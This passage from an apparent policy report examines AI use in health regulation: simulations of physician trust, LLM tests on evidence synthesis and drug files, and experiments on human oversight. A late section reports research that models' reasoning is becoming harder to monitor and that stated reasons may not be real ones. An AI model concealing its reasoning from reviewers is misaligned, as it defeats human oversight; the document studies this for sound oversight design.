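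When there are two possible answers, the share of right decisions with AI is competence × (1 − trust) + AI accuracy × trust. The model can also show how much the physician matters. Reverse her answer, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the final decision changes. It changes in a share of cases equal to 1 − trust. For a physician with a competence of 0.6 and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the results are:

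| Trust in the AI | Right decisions | Decisions that depend on the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 10% |

Every increase in trust improves the decisions and reduces the physician's part in them. An agency that wanted only accuracy would choose the bottom row, where the human role has almost disappeared without any conflict. There is no such trade-off when the physician is more accurate than the AI. A physician whose competence and certainty are both 0.9 is right 82% of the time alone, but only 63% of the time if her trust is 0.9 in an AI that is right 60% of the time.

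Hofmann reports that an AI with 60% accuracy improved the results of 22 of the 27 physician types, and that competent but uncertain physicians gained the most. Part of that gain occurs only because the simulation's rule for decisions with AI leaves out self-doubt. When a physician with a competence of 0.9 and a certainty of 0.3 works alone, self-doubt makes her abandon most of her right answers, and she is right only 34% of the time. With a trust of 0.3 in an AI that is wrong 70% of the time, she is right 72% of the time.

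That rule reproduces the median gain of about 50% that Hofmann reports for the most accurate AI. But he also reports a median gain of 28.1% from an AI that is right half the time and only 15.5% from one that is right 60% of the time. Under this rule, a more accurate AI can never help less, so at least one of those two figures is probably a mistake.

In a further experiment, the AI reported its confidence, which averaged about 0.8 when it was right and 0.3 when it was wrong. A physician with a trust of 0.6 would adopt the AI's answer in about 69% of disagreements when the AI was right and about 10% when it was wrong. An AI this good at recognising its own mistakes would let people keep their influence where it is most useful, in the cases the AI gets wrong. Hofmann acknowledges that real systems may report their confidence less accurately, and that he didn't test the model on real physicians.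 The simulated physicians also never gain or lose skill, and every question they face has a right answer, unlike a decision about whether to close schools.

Brookings' *The human factor* also uses an agent-based model, but to study how opinions of health AI spread through people's own experiences and those of others. Brookings (2024) calls the work a set of "thought experiments" because there is so little data on how people take up AI, and the description also fits SOHAI-Chess.

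### What a better simulation would need

A simulation of health regulation should start with case files. Some should raise questions with checkable answers, such as whether a company's statistics are correct, and the AI's accuracy matters for these. Others should depend on a value judgment, such as how much risk is acceptable, and for these the simulation would have to record whose values the decision followed.

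The simulation should also limit reviewers' time. Suppose a reviewer works 40 hours a week and spends eight hours on each of five files. The agency brings in AI to draft the assessments and cuts staff until each reviewer has 20 files a week, or two hours for each. If a proper check takes four hours, she can check ten files and has to sign the other ten on trust. Her judgement can now affect at most half of the decisions, even though she and the AI have not disagreed about anything. Her skill should also change with practice, so that the simulation can show whether she could still find a mistake after five years.

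The managers and politicians who control these conditions belong in the model too. They should be able to change the number of staff positions, let the AI decide routine files by itself, or require a human signature. A model without them can't show the most likely ways people would lose or keep their roles.

Researchers could also replace the AI agent's six numbers with an actual LLM, give it realistic files and instructions, and repeat the simulation whenever a new model comes out. This would cost more than a web application with sliders, but it would remove most of the guesswork about cooperation, autonomy and capability.

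The main result should be a measure of human influence, such as the share of decisions that change when the reviewer's judgement changes, reported alongside decision quality. To test the simulation, researchers would need records from an agency that introduced AI in stages. They could fit the simulation's parameters to the first stage and then predict how often reviewers changed the outcome in the second.

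## Tests of AI on regulatory and policy work

Researchers have already tested LLMs on many of the tasks that such a simulation would contain, including searching for trials, judging their quality, rebuilding cost-effectiveness models and rationing scarce treatments, and have compared the results with human experts' work. Most of these tests cover a single task, so they show which steps AI could take over but not how well it would handle a whole drug approval. The models tested mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and agencies can now use much stronger ones.

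### Finding the evidence

A coverage decision usually draws on a systematic review, an attempt to find and combine every relevant study on a question. Suppose NICE is assessing a new asthma drug. Reviewers write down which kinds of trial they will include, search databases, and use titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant papers. They read the remaining papers in full, extract the numbers, and judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its results. A meta-analysis then combines the trials into one estimate of the drug's effect, which informs guidelines for doctors and is used to calculate the drug's cost per QALY.

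*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first posted in 2025, compared otto-SR, an LLM-based system, with graduate-level researchers. The screening test used 32,357 citations from five reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant studies the screener discards.

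| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy of extracted data | 93.1% | 79.7% |

If a search found 10,000 papers and 100 of them were relevant, otto-SR would keep about 97 of the relevant papers and about 208 irrelevant ones. The researchers would keep about 82 relevant papers and about 188 irrelevant ones. The AI would find about 15 more relevant studies but leave about 20 more irrelevant papers to rule out later.

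The same team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation whose reviews many guideline writers rely on. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 the original authors had found, though some of the extra ones may be newer. After two people checked the output, the combined results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. Cao, who leads the project at the University of Toronto, told a conference in May 2026 that the 12 reviews took two days and would have taken people about 12 work-years. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system runs on models such as GPT-4.1 and is not yet public.

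The original Cochrane reviews were public, so their lists of included trials may have been in the model's training data. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper, while an honest one scores 68%. Those lists could have helped otto-SR find the 64 original studies, but not the studies missing from them.

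Another test partly avoids the problem. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested models on two published reviews, two unfinished ones and a review of economic evaluations. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and cut the workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut it by up to 99%, but missed 23% of the eligible studies in one review. These are old, cheap models, so current AI can probably at least match the better results.

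*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* notes that in earlier tests, models struggled with nuanced inclusion criteria and borderline cases. They may also favour randomised trials over observational studies if trials were more common in their training data. This bias would do little harm in a review of asthma drugs, but more in a review of school closures, where most evidence is observational.

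In screening for a systematic review, wrongly discarding a study is worse than wrongly keeping one. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that a person will presumably catch an irrelevant paper when reading it in full, but a discarded paper gets no second look. One remedy is to use the AI as a second screener. A person who screens abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of excluding a relevant study, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025).

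Suppose the person misses 13 of every 100 relevant studies, the AI misses three, and the team keeps any study that either of them selects. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss fewer than one in 100. The AI will find about 13 studies that the person missed, but the person will find only about three that the AI missed. An agency with a tight budget might decide that finding those three isn't worth paying someone to do the work.

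At least one real appraisal has relied on AI-assisted systematic reviews. *Can AI-Assisted SLRs Meet HTA Standards?* (2026) describes two that a company submitted to NICE. The external experts who examined the submission found the methods appropriate and accepted the use of AI to select studies, but they wanted more openness about how data were extracted and studies were appraised. NICE raised no concerns about the reviews in its final draft guidance.

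### Judging the quality of studies

Deciding whether to believe a number is harder than copying it from a paper. Reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias with a standard tool, which covers points such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether many patients dropped out. On 345 studies, otto-SR's ratings agreed closely with a human reference standard for randomised trials (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and observational studies (0.95), but less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

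Other tests found much weaker agreement. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, LLMs matched Cochrane's overall rating in 57.5% of cases on one version of the risk-of-bias tool and 70% on another. The gap is partly due to the measure, because the otto-SR statistic gives partial credit for near misses, unlike a simple percentage. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that the model's overall ratings agreed with people's much more often than some pairs of human reviewers agree with each other, but clearly less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

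Human disagreement limits how well any AI can score. The comparison with Cochrane included judgments of whether researchers had selectively reported a trial's results. On this question, the LLMs agreed with the study's own human reviewers in 93.8% of cases but with Cochrane's in only 73.8%. The two groups of reviewers must therefore have disagreed with each other in at least 20% of cases, and nobody could have matched both groups in those cases.

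Results were similar in health economics. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* tested an LLM that rated 110 papers on 26 checklist items. Eight people reviewed its 2,860 ratings and disagreed with 25.3% of them. Agreement on individual checklist items ranged from 28.2% to 95.5%, but after adjusting for chance agreement, the highest score was only 0.43, where 0 means no better than chance. The LLM never fabricated information. It and the reviewers disagreed about whether papers had supported their claims well enough, which is a matter of judgement.

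### Rebuilding a cost-effectiveness model

A cost-effectiveness model is a program, often a large spreadsheet, that follows imaginary patients through states such as "stable", "worse" and "dead" and adds up their costs and QALYs. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes three tests the agency ran with two outside companies.

In the simplest test, OpenAI's o4-mini checked a NICE model of asthma care for errors. A program changed the model's inputs, and the AI judged whether the outputs changed as they should. For instance, if every health state has a quality of life of zero, the model should produce no QALYs. NICE's economist and the AI both passed the model on 12 of the 14 checks, and one check didn't apply. They disagreed on the check that set quality of life to zero. The economist passed the model, but the AI correctly failed it, because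 the economist had forgotten to reset the values for age and sex.

In a harder test, AI used a written outline and a spreadsheet of inputs to rebuild a published NICE model about medicines that cause dependence. The new version led to the same conclusions about cost-effectiveness, and a line-by-line check found only three errors in 1,500 lines of code. But total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. These differences are more striking because the original may well have been in the training data.

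Estima Scientific, the company that ran this test, attributed most of the difference to the AI and the human developers making different assumptions. A reviewer who checks the code could therefore find all three errors and still miss the main reason the results differed. NICE suggests that an economist should step in wherever the AI has to make a pivotal assumption.

A 23% difference didn't change the conclusion here, but it could in other cases. If a drug costs £30,000 per QALY and the AI's version raises its costs by 23%, the figure becomes £36,900, above the top of NICE's new range.

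In the last test, an AI tool adapted an American cost-effectiveness model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab for Britain. When it first tried to reproduce the original, it got $360,000 per QALY instead of $236,000, probably because it started from different costs. Experts chose which inputs needed British values, and the tool found sources for them and updated the code. NICE couldn't determine how accurate the British version was, because no published British model was similar enough to compare it with.

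### Reading and analysing drug files

Some tasks in drug regulation have clearer answers. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually shows that its tablet delivers the active ingredient into the blood much as the original does, instead of repeating the original trials. A statistical rule defines how close the two must be. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tested an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on simulated studies of this kind, and the agent reached the same decisions as the validated rule. A completed analysis took about five minutes and cost about $1.50. Because the studies were simulated, the model can't have remembered the answers, but the agent used fixed statistical tools for the calculations, which probably made the task much easier.

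Models do less well at reading a drug's official label, a long document that sets out its approved uses, doses, warnings and trial results. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with assessors at the US Food and Drug Administration to write questions about these labels. Some questions ask for a single fact, some require combining several passages, and some can't be answered from the label, so the model should decline. The researchers tested models with and without the label and found substantial gaps in their ability to stick to the text, find information in long documents and decline when they should.

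General writing about medicines mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as the limits on its safe use, while official labels don't have this imbalance. *LABEL* (2026) finds that LLMs show the same imbalance as the general writing. A reviewer who asks a model about a drug without giving it the label may therefore get more information about why to approve the drug than about whom it could harm. Providing the label should help, but the results from Xiong and colleagues suggest that it doesn't solve the problem.

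Companies have an interest in simulating their reviewers. *AI-Driven Simulation of FDA DCOA Review to Inform Evidence Planning*, written partly by staff at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, describes AI agents that simulate a discussion between a company and the regulator. *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique* uses GPT-5.4 to draft the kind of critique that NICE's external experts write. The developers chose a lung cancer appraisal released after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't repeat the real critique from memory. They also restricted it to facts in the company's submission. This discourages fabrication but prevents the model from pointing out an unfavourable study that the company omitted, which is one of the most useful things a human critic can do.

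### When past decisions are the answer key

Anyone can check the agent's answers on the generic drug test by applying the rule to the data. Screening studies for a review is partly checkable, because a second reader can confirm that a study belongs but can't know whether others are missing without searching again. Building a cost-effectiveness model is more open-ended, since competent economists can defend different assumptions, and deciding whether to close schools is even more open-ended.

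Tests of open-ended work often use past human decisions as the answer key. Matching them shows that an AI can imitate the committee, which is useful only if the committee was right. In the check on NICE's asthma model, scoring by agreement with the economist counted one of the AI's answers as a mistake, and the human error was found only because somebody looked into the disagreement. The otto-SR screening test has the same weakness because its answer key was the original reviewers' choices. If they overlooked a relevant trial and the AI kept it, the AI lost a point.

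A program can also agree with a committee most of the time without assessing any drugs. If a committee approved 85 of its last 100 drugs, a program that approves everything agrees with it 85% of the time and misses every refusal. Cardoso, Machado-Rugolo and colleagues (2025), in *Application Of Natural Language Processing To Predict Final Recommendation*, trained several text models on three quarters of 389 reports by Brazil's coverage committee and tested them on the rest. They wanted to learn which factors are associated with approval, which is a sensible use for such predictions. The study would be a weak test of whether AI could replace the committee, because the committee's reports already contain much of the human assessment.

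A program's accuracy at predicting regulatory decisions can also fall because the regulator changes. At the US Food and Drug Administration, committees of outside experts vote on some new drugs, and the agency then decides. Joseph Daval found that the agency's action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases (88%) between 2010 and 2021, as reported in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). A program that simply copied the committees' votes would have looked like an excellent predictor. In 2025 the agency went against its committees in three of seven cases, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, so the same program would have been right 57% of the time. Seven cases are very few, but the drop would reflect a change at the agency and would not show whether the program could evaluate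 drugs.

Agreement with earlier decisions is least informative for a new kind of case, such as the first gene therapy for a disease, because there are no earlier decisions to compare with. A better test for open-ended work would have experts judge the AI's reasoning and a human assessor's without knowing which is which, and then follow what happened to the drug, which would take years.

### Rationing choices

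As with NICE's threshold, even a perfect record of people's preferences would not establish the right answers about rationing. Researchers have long asked members of the public and professionals who should get a kidney when there are too few. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which puts such dilemmas to LLMs, notes that people disagree and hesitate a great deal even in carefully controlled experiments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that individual answers are also unstable, and examines whether LLMs reproduce this human disagreement or settle on strategies of their own.

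If 60% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients and 40% to the sicker one, an AI that always chose the younger would agree with the majority every time and ignore the other 40%. An elected body can at least debate such a split and revisit it.

LLMs seem to agree with each other. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on decisions about rare diseases in which principles of medical ethics conflicted. All 11 favoured justice over the other principles. Justice can mean giving everyone the same, giving more to those in greater need, or correcting for disadvantage, and the models most often chose to distribute resources equally.

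Suppose a health service has £1 million to spend on 1,000 patients with a mild condition and ten with a severe rare disease that costs £50,000 per patient to treat. An equal split gives everyone about £990, which is too little to treat any of the ten. Treating the ten first costs £500,000 and leaves £500 for each of the others. NICE's much higher threshold for ultra-rare diseases is closer to the second approach, so a model that followed its default tendency might depart from NICE's stated policy.

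NICE could tell the model to follow NICE's policy, and a capable model would probably do so in most cases. The model's own inclination matters when the instructions don't cover a choice, such as which assumption to use in a cost-effectiveness analysis. If many countries used similar models, they might also end up making these choices the same way without having decided to.

### The conditions that evidence bodies set

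The main producers of systematic reviews allow the use of AI under certain conditions, set out in a joint position by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (Flemyng and colleagues, November 2025). Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They have to show that AI won't compromise the review's rigour, use it with human oversight, and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. They generally don't need to declare AI help with spelling and grammar.

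The position relies on more detailed guidance called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Cochrane has published part of the March 2026 version, and Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain how it treats the main tasks:

| Task | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exploring the literature with an AI agent | Acceptable, but not for the formal search |
| Screening, data extraction, quality assessment | Authors test the tool's performance within their own review |
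| Framing the question, drafting text, translating searches | A person checks the output itself |

The second condition allows looser oversight than the third. Authors who have tested a screening tool on a sample may let it screen the rest without reading each decision. Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of a continuously updated review informing national policy on climate and health. If the tool performs well enough, it could make the screening decisions itself, as long as it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. People would then move from taking part in each decision ("in the loop") to supervising the process ("on the loop").

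Flemyng and Lenkewitz acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for "well enough". Cochrane is trying to provide better evidence by testing two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which it chose from 48 submissions. Cochrane Caribbean's *Cochrane Launches Pioneering Study to Assess AI Tools in Evidence Synthesis* describes a comparison of the tools with the usual two human reviewers across about 15 review updates. Cochrane plans to finish the study in the second half of 2026. Because these are updates of real reviews, the study should also show how the tools perform on papers too recent to be in their training data.

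NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* requires anyone who submits evidence to NICE, including companies, to declare their use of AI, justify it and remain accountable for the content. AI should add to human involvement, not replace it, which for NICE means having "a capable and informed human in the loop". NICE considers it higher-risk to use AI to estimate how well one treatment works compared with another, and wants those results checked against other methods. It last reviewed the statement in August 2024, before most of the tests described here. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) still listed the statement as current guidance in February 2026.

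In its plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE promises more detailed rules, in the form of a best-practice framework, by March 2027. It also sets a goal of halving the staff time spent on each piece of guidance by 2030. NICE could reach that goal by saving hours on searching and coding while its committees and economists spend as long as before on the assumptions and value judgments. It could also do so by cutting the time for checking, which would leave a "capable and informed human" less time to understand the work being checked.

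The experts in NICE's modelling project also warned of the risk of deskilling, particularly among junior economists. NICE proposes a "mock" appraisal as the next step, run alongside a standard appraisal of the same product, in which AI would help write either the company's submission or the experts' critique. It also wants future tests to record the hours people spend supervising the AI, which its own tests did not.

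## Experiments on people who check AI output

In their conditions for using AI, NICE and Cochrane assume that a person who checks its work will catch its mistakes. US policymakers make the same assumption. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in the current wave of US policy on government AI, from the White House's framework to state legislation.

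Researchers can test how well people check AI output by giving them a task with known answers, showing some of them an AI's advice, and comparing their results with those of people working alone. Better experiments also measure the AI alone, which shows whether the person improved on it.

### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Suppose an AI drafts a drug assessment that doesn't mention heart problems. A reviewer might never open the heart data because the draft gave her no reason to. Or she might see three cases of heart failure in the file and still sign the assessment, assuming the software had taken them into account. The second mistake is more worrying because she had seen the evidence.

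Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits one's prejudices and questioning it when it doesn't. A reviewer who thinks small foreign manufacturers cut corners might accept an AI's warning about one of them at once but double-check the same warning about a famous company.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) looked for both biases in a series of experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

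The next experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had broken shortly before. Public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about, and one study can't show whether their caution would last.

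These experiments on automation bias tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. They are good evidence that people don't, but only weak evidence that people check an algorithm's advice well, because the result would have been the same if participants had accepted bad advice equally from both.

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who deal directly with the public and use algorithmic tools in their decisions. They most often reported combining the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are a poor way to detect automation bias, because someone who has stopped checking may not have noticed. They are better at detecting when officials ignore a good tool, since officials usually know they are doing it.

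### Better than the person, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

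In October 2026 the same researchers published an update for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

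The numbers are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means the average pair scores at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's results.

An agency could cite either row. If the law or the agency's own principles rule out letting the AI decide, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and on average AI helps them. If the agency is free to remove the person, the bottom row supports doing so wherever the AI performs better than the person.

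Relative ability made the biggest difference in the 2024 analysis. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
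| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. People who could barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one couldn't tell when to overrule the software, so they lowered its score. This makes human checking less dependable as a long-term safeguard, because it works best while the AI is worse at the task than the reviewer. As the AI improves, a reviewer who was useful in 2024 may make results worse in 2027, even if she is as good at her job as before.

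The effect also differed significantly by type of task. Decision tasks, in which people chose between fixed options, showed losses (−0.27), while creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed gains (0.19), though from only 34 results, too few to rule out chance. A drug assessment involves both, since drafting it is a creation task and recommending approval or refusal is a decision task. These results suggest that people and AI would do better writing the assessment together than having a person accept or reject the AI's verdict. But in over 95% of the systems analyzed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most agencies expect oversight to work.

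The averages may not apply directly to a health agency, because results varied enormously between experiments and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The 2024 analysis included doctors and students, but also crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experienced reviewers might gain more than the average suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 results measured how the AI performed alone. It also excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, so it probably provides little evidence about the newest models. An agency still can't assume that adding a person makes a system safer, and has to measure the effect on its own work.

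### When a check adds errors

A reviewer can introduce errors as well as fix them. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts and 3% of them are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong drafts but introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones, perhaps by changing a dose that was right. She leaves 12 of the 30 wrong drafts uncorrected and spoils about 10 of the 970 correct ones, so the number of wrong drafts falls from 30 to about 22.

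If a better model gets only 1% wrong and the reviewer is as good as before, she leaves four of the ten errors and adds about ten of her own. The total rises from 10 to about 14.

To find the point where the check stops helping, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and s the share of correct drafts that she spoils. She removes ce errors per draft and adds s(1 − e). The two are equal when

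e = s / (c + s) = 0.01 / 0.61 ≈ 1.6%.

| AI error rate | Errors before the check | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 29.5 |
| 3% | 30 | 21.7 |
| 1.6% | 16 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 13.9 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 10.8 |

At the bottom of the table, where the AI error rate is 1%, catching more errors hardly helps. A reviewer who caught every error would still spoil 9.9 correct drafts, leaving the number of wrong drafts almost unchanged. To reduce that number at her old catch rate, she would have to spoil fewer correct drafts, no more than about 0.6% of them.

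Much of the work in health regulation is still above this threshold. Otto-SR, the system for systematic reviews, got about 6.9% of extracted data points wrong, or 69 per 1,000. The same imaginary reviewer would cut that to about 37. But graduate-level researchers who extracted the data themselves got about 20% wrong, so 1% may be too low an estimate of how often a person would change a correct number to a wrong one. If she did that 5% of the time, her review would raise the total from 69 errors to about 74.

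The calculation counts all errors equally, but weighting them by harm can reverse the result. Suppose the AI's errors are five times as harmful as the reviewer's, because it sometimes overlooks a deadly side effect while she mostly introduces small inconsistencies. With an AI error rate of 1%, review then reduces the harm from 50 units to about 30, and the break-even rate drops to about 0.3%. The result could also shift the other way if she fixes typing errors but misses the side effect.

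It also assumes that her catch rate stays the same as the AI improves. That rate may well fall, because it's hard to keep looking for something that almost never turns up and a better model's mistakes are probably subtler. If she caught only 40% of the 1% model's errors, she would leave the agency with about 16 errors instead of 14.

Deliberate manipulation is a bigger omission. An error rate measured on last year's files does not account for a company that has since learned to game the model. A person who reads the files differently from the model might notice the manipulation. That makes her worth keeping even if she adds a few errors of her own in ordinary years, much as a household keeps its insurance in years without a fire.

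This calculation leaves out accountability. A legislature might knowingly accept four extra errors per 1,000 in return for having someone who can explain each decision, but the explanation is of little use if the reviewer didn't understand the draft.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some require human input to be "meaningful". An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Discretion helps only if people overrule the machine in the right cases, which the hotel reviewers could not do. Requiring "meaningful" input is the right goal, but it leaves open whether anybody can provide it.

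Green finds that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimize tools that should never have been used. Suppose patient groups discover that an agency's software underestimates side effects in older people. The agency replies that the software only advises and that a trained official makes every decision. That reply ends the argument about the software, even though the official has no better information about older patients than the software does.

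His alternative, institutional oversight, requires evidence and democratic approval in advance. Under it, a drug agency would have to know e, c and s from the sum above before anyone relied on the check.

The experiments support only part of Green's case. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds oversaw it well, and on average people did better with AI than without it. The officials in Snow's study didn't describe themselves as rubber stamps. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong. But Green is still right to demand evidence, because nobody can tell in advance whether a given task is more like the bird task or the hotel review task.

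Other researchers treat poor oversight as a design problem. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they propose dividing the work into at least three layers. At a drug agency, a reviewer would correct individual drafts, developers would look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer could order changes to the system. The monthly totals might clearly show that the software does poorly with older patients, even if no single file revealed it.

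Gaube and colleagues also separate three goals that rules about "oversight" tend not to distinguish. A person may only need to take over when the system fails, or may need to detect its errors, or to make the pair perform better than either would alone. Someone who takes over must still be able to do the work, but doesn't have to improve on the AI every day. An agency could reasonably keep reviewers as backups even after they had stopped improving ordinary drafts, provided that it stated this purpose and didn't present them as a quality check.

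Under Green's proposal, public approval can become a formality too, if legislators have to vote on a technical report that few of them understand. The proposal also sets a higher standard for the AI system than for existing human procedures, which hardly any agency has shown to work. Where patients are dying in a queue, more may die while a tool that would shorten it goes through a long approval process. Running the tool alongside the old procedure for a few months, without letting it affect any decision, would supply much of the evidence with less delay.

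### Reasoning that leaves no text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer could read it to check a recommendation, but this check is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

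One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. Without doing so, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. The limit for models AISI had previously tested was problems that would take about six minutes.

The result shows that a model can do substantial analysis without writing any of it down for a reviewer to read. These were mathematics problems, so it doesn't show that models omit important steps from drug assessments. Since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, a reviewer who is convinced by a draft's reasons for disregarding the dropouts in a trial still doesn't know how the model treats dropouts.

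But she can check the draft's claims. She can look up the number of dropouts in the trial data and see whether the patients who left were sicker than the ones who stayed. She can also rerun the model with one fact changed, such as the number of liver damage cases, to see whether the recommendation depends on it.

### Making the check work

Most of these checks take time, which is often cut first. Green cited tight schedules and heavy caseloads in the Financial Times as one reason human oversight fails (Ford School, University of Michigan, 2025). Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. Records, rather than experiments, would show whether agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration give their reviewers enough time.

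Reading fewer drafts is one way to find the time, and it can also reduce errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 30 errors, suppose the software flags the 500 drafts in which it has the least confidence, which contain 25 of the errors, and the reviewer reads only those. She misses ten of those errors, spoils about five correct drafts and never sees the five errors in the other half. That leaves about 20 errors, two fewer than when she read everything. The unflagged half has an error rate of 1%, which is below the break-even point, so reading it would add more errors than it removed. The method depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its errors, and an application designed to fool the model would probably end up in the unread half.

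Another method, which Green discusses, is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This prevents her from anchoring on the AI's recommendation, and she and the agency can then look closely at the points where the two judgements differ. Systematic reviewers have long worked this way, with two people screening the same abstracts separately. But to judge a whole drug application independently, the reviewer has to do the whole assessment, which removes most of the saving from using AI. An agency could reserve full independent assessments for the most important drugs and a random share of the rest, or ask reviewers to judge only the two or three points that decide the case before seeing the AI's answer.

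Colleagues can also help a reviewer check AI output. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) point out that oversight in hospitals is rarely one person's work. Senior doctors question junior ones about their reasoning, specialists meet to agree on a treatment, and a named consultant takes responsibility. The paper also notes that junior staff may hesitate to challenge their seniors. It analyses how hospitals are organised and does not test whether teams catch more AI errors. An expert committee that questioned a reviewer about an AI's draft would at least find out quickly whether she had understood it.

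Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having people check the AI's output. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support firm conclusions. By 2026 there were more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs with some division of labour did better than pairs without it, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two partners working alone. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI explained its advice, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

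The agency has to find out whether any such arrangement works, and knowing how often reviewers overrule the AI isn't enough. If they overrule it in 1% of cases, the AI could be excellent, or the reviewers could have stopped reading its output.

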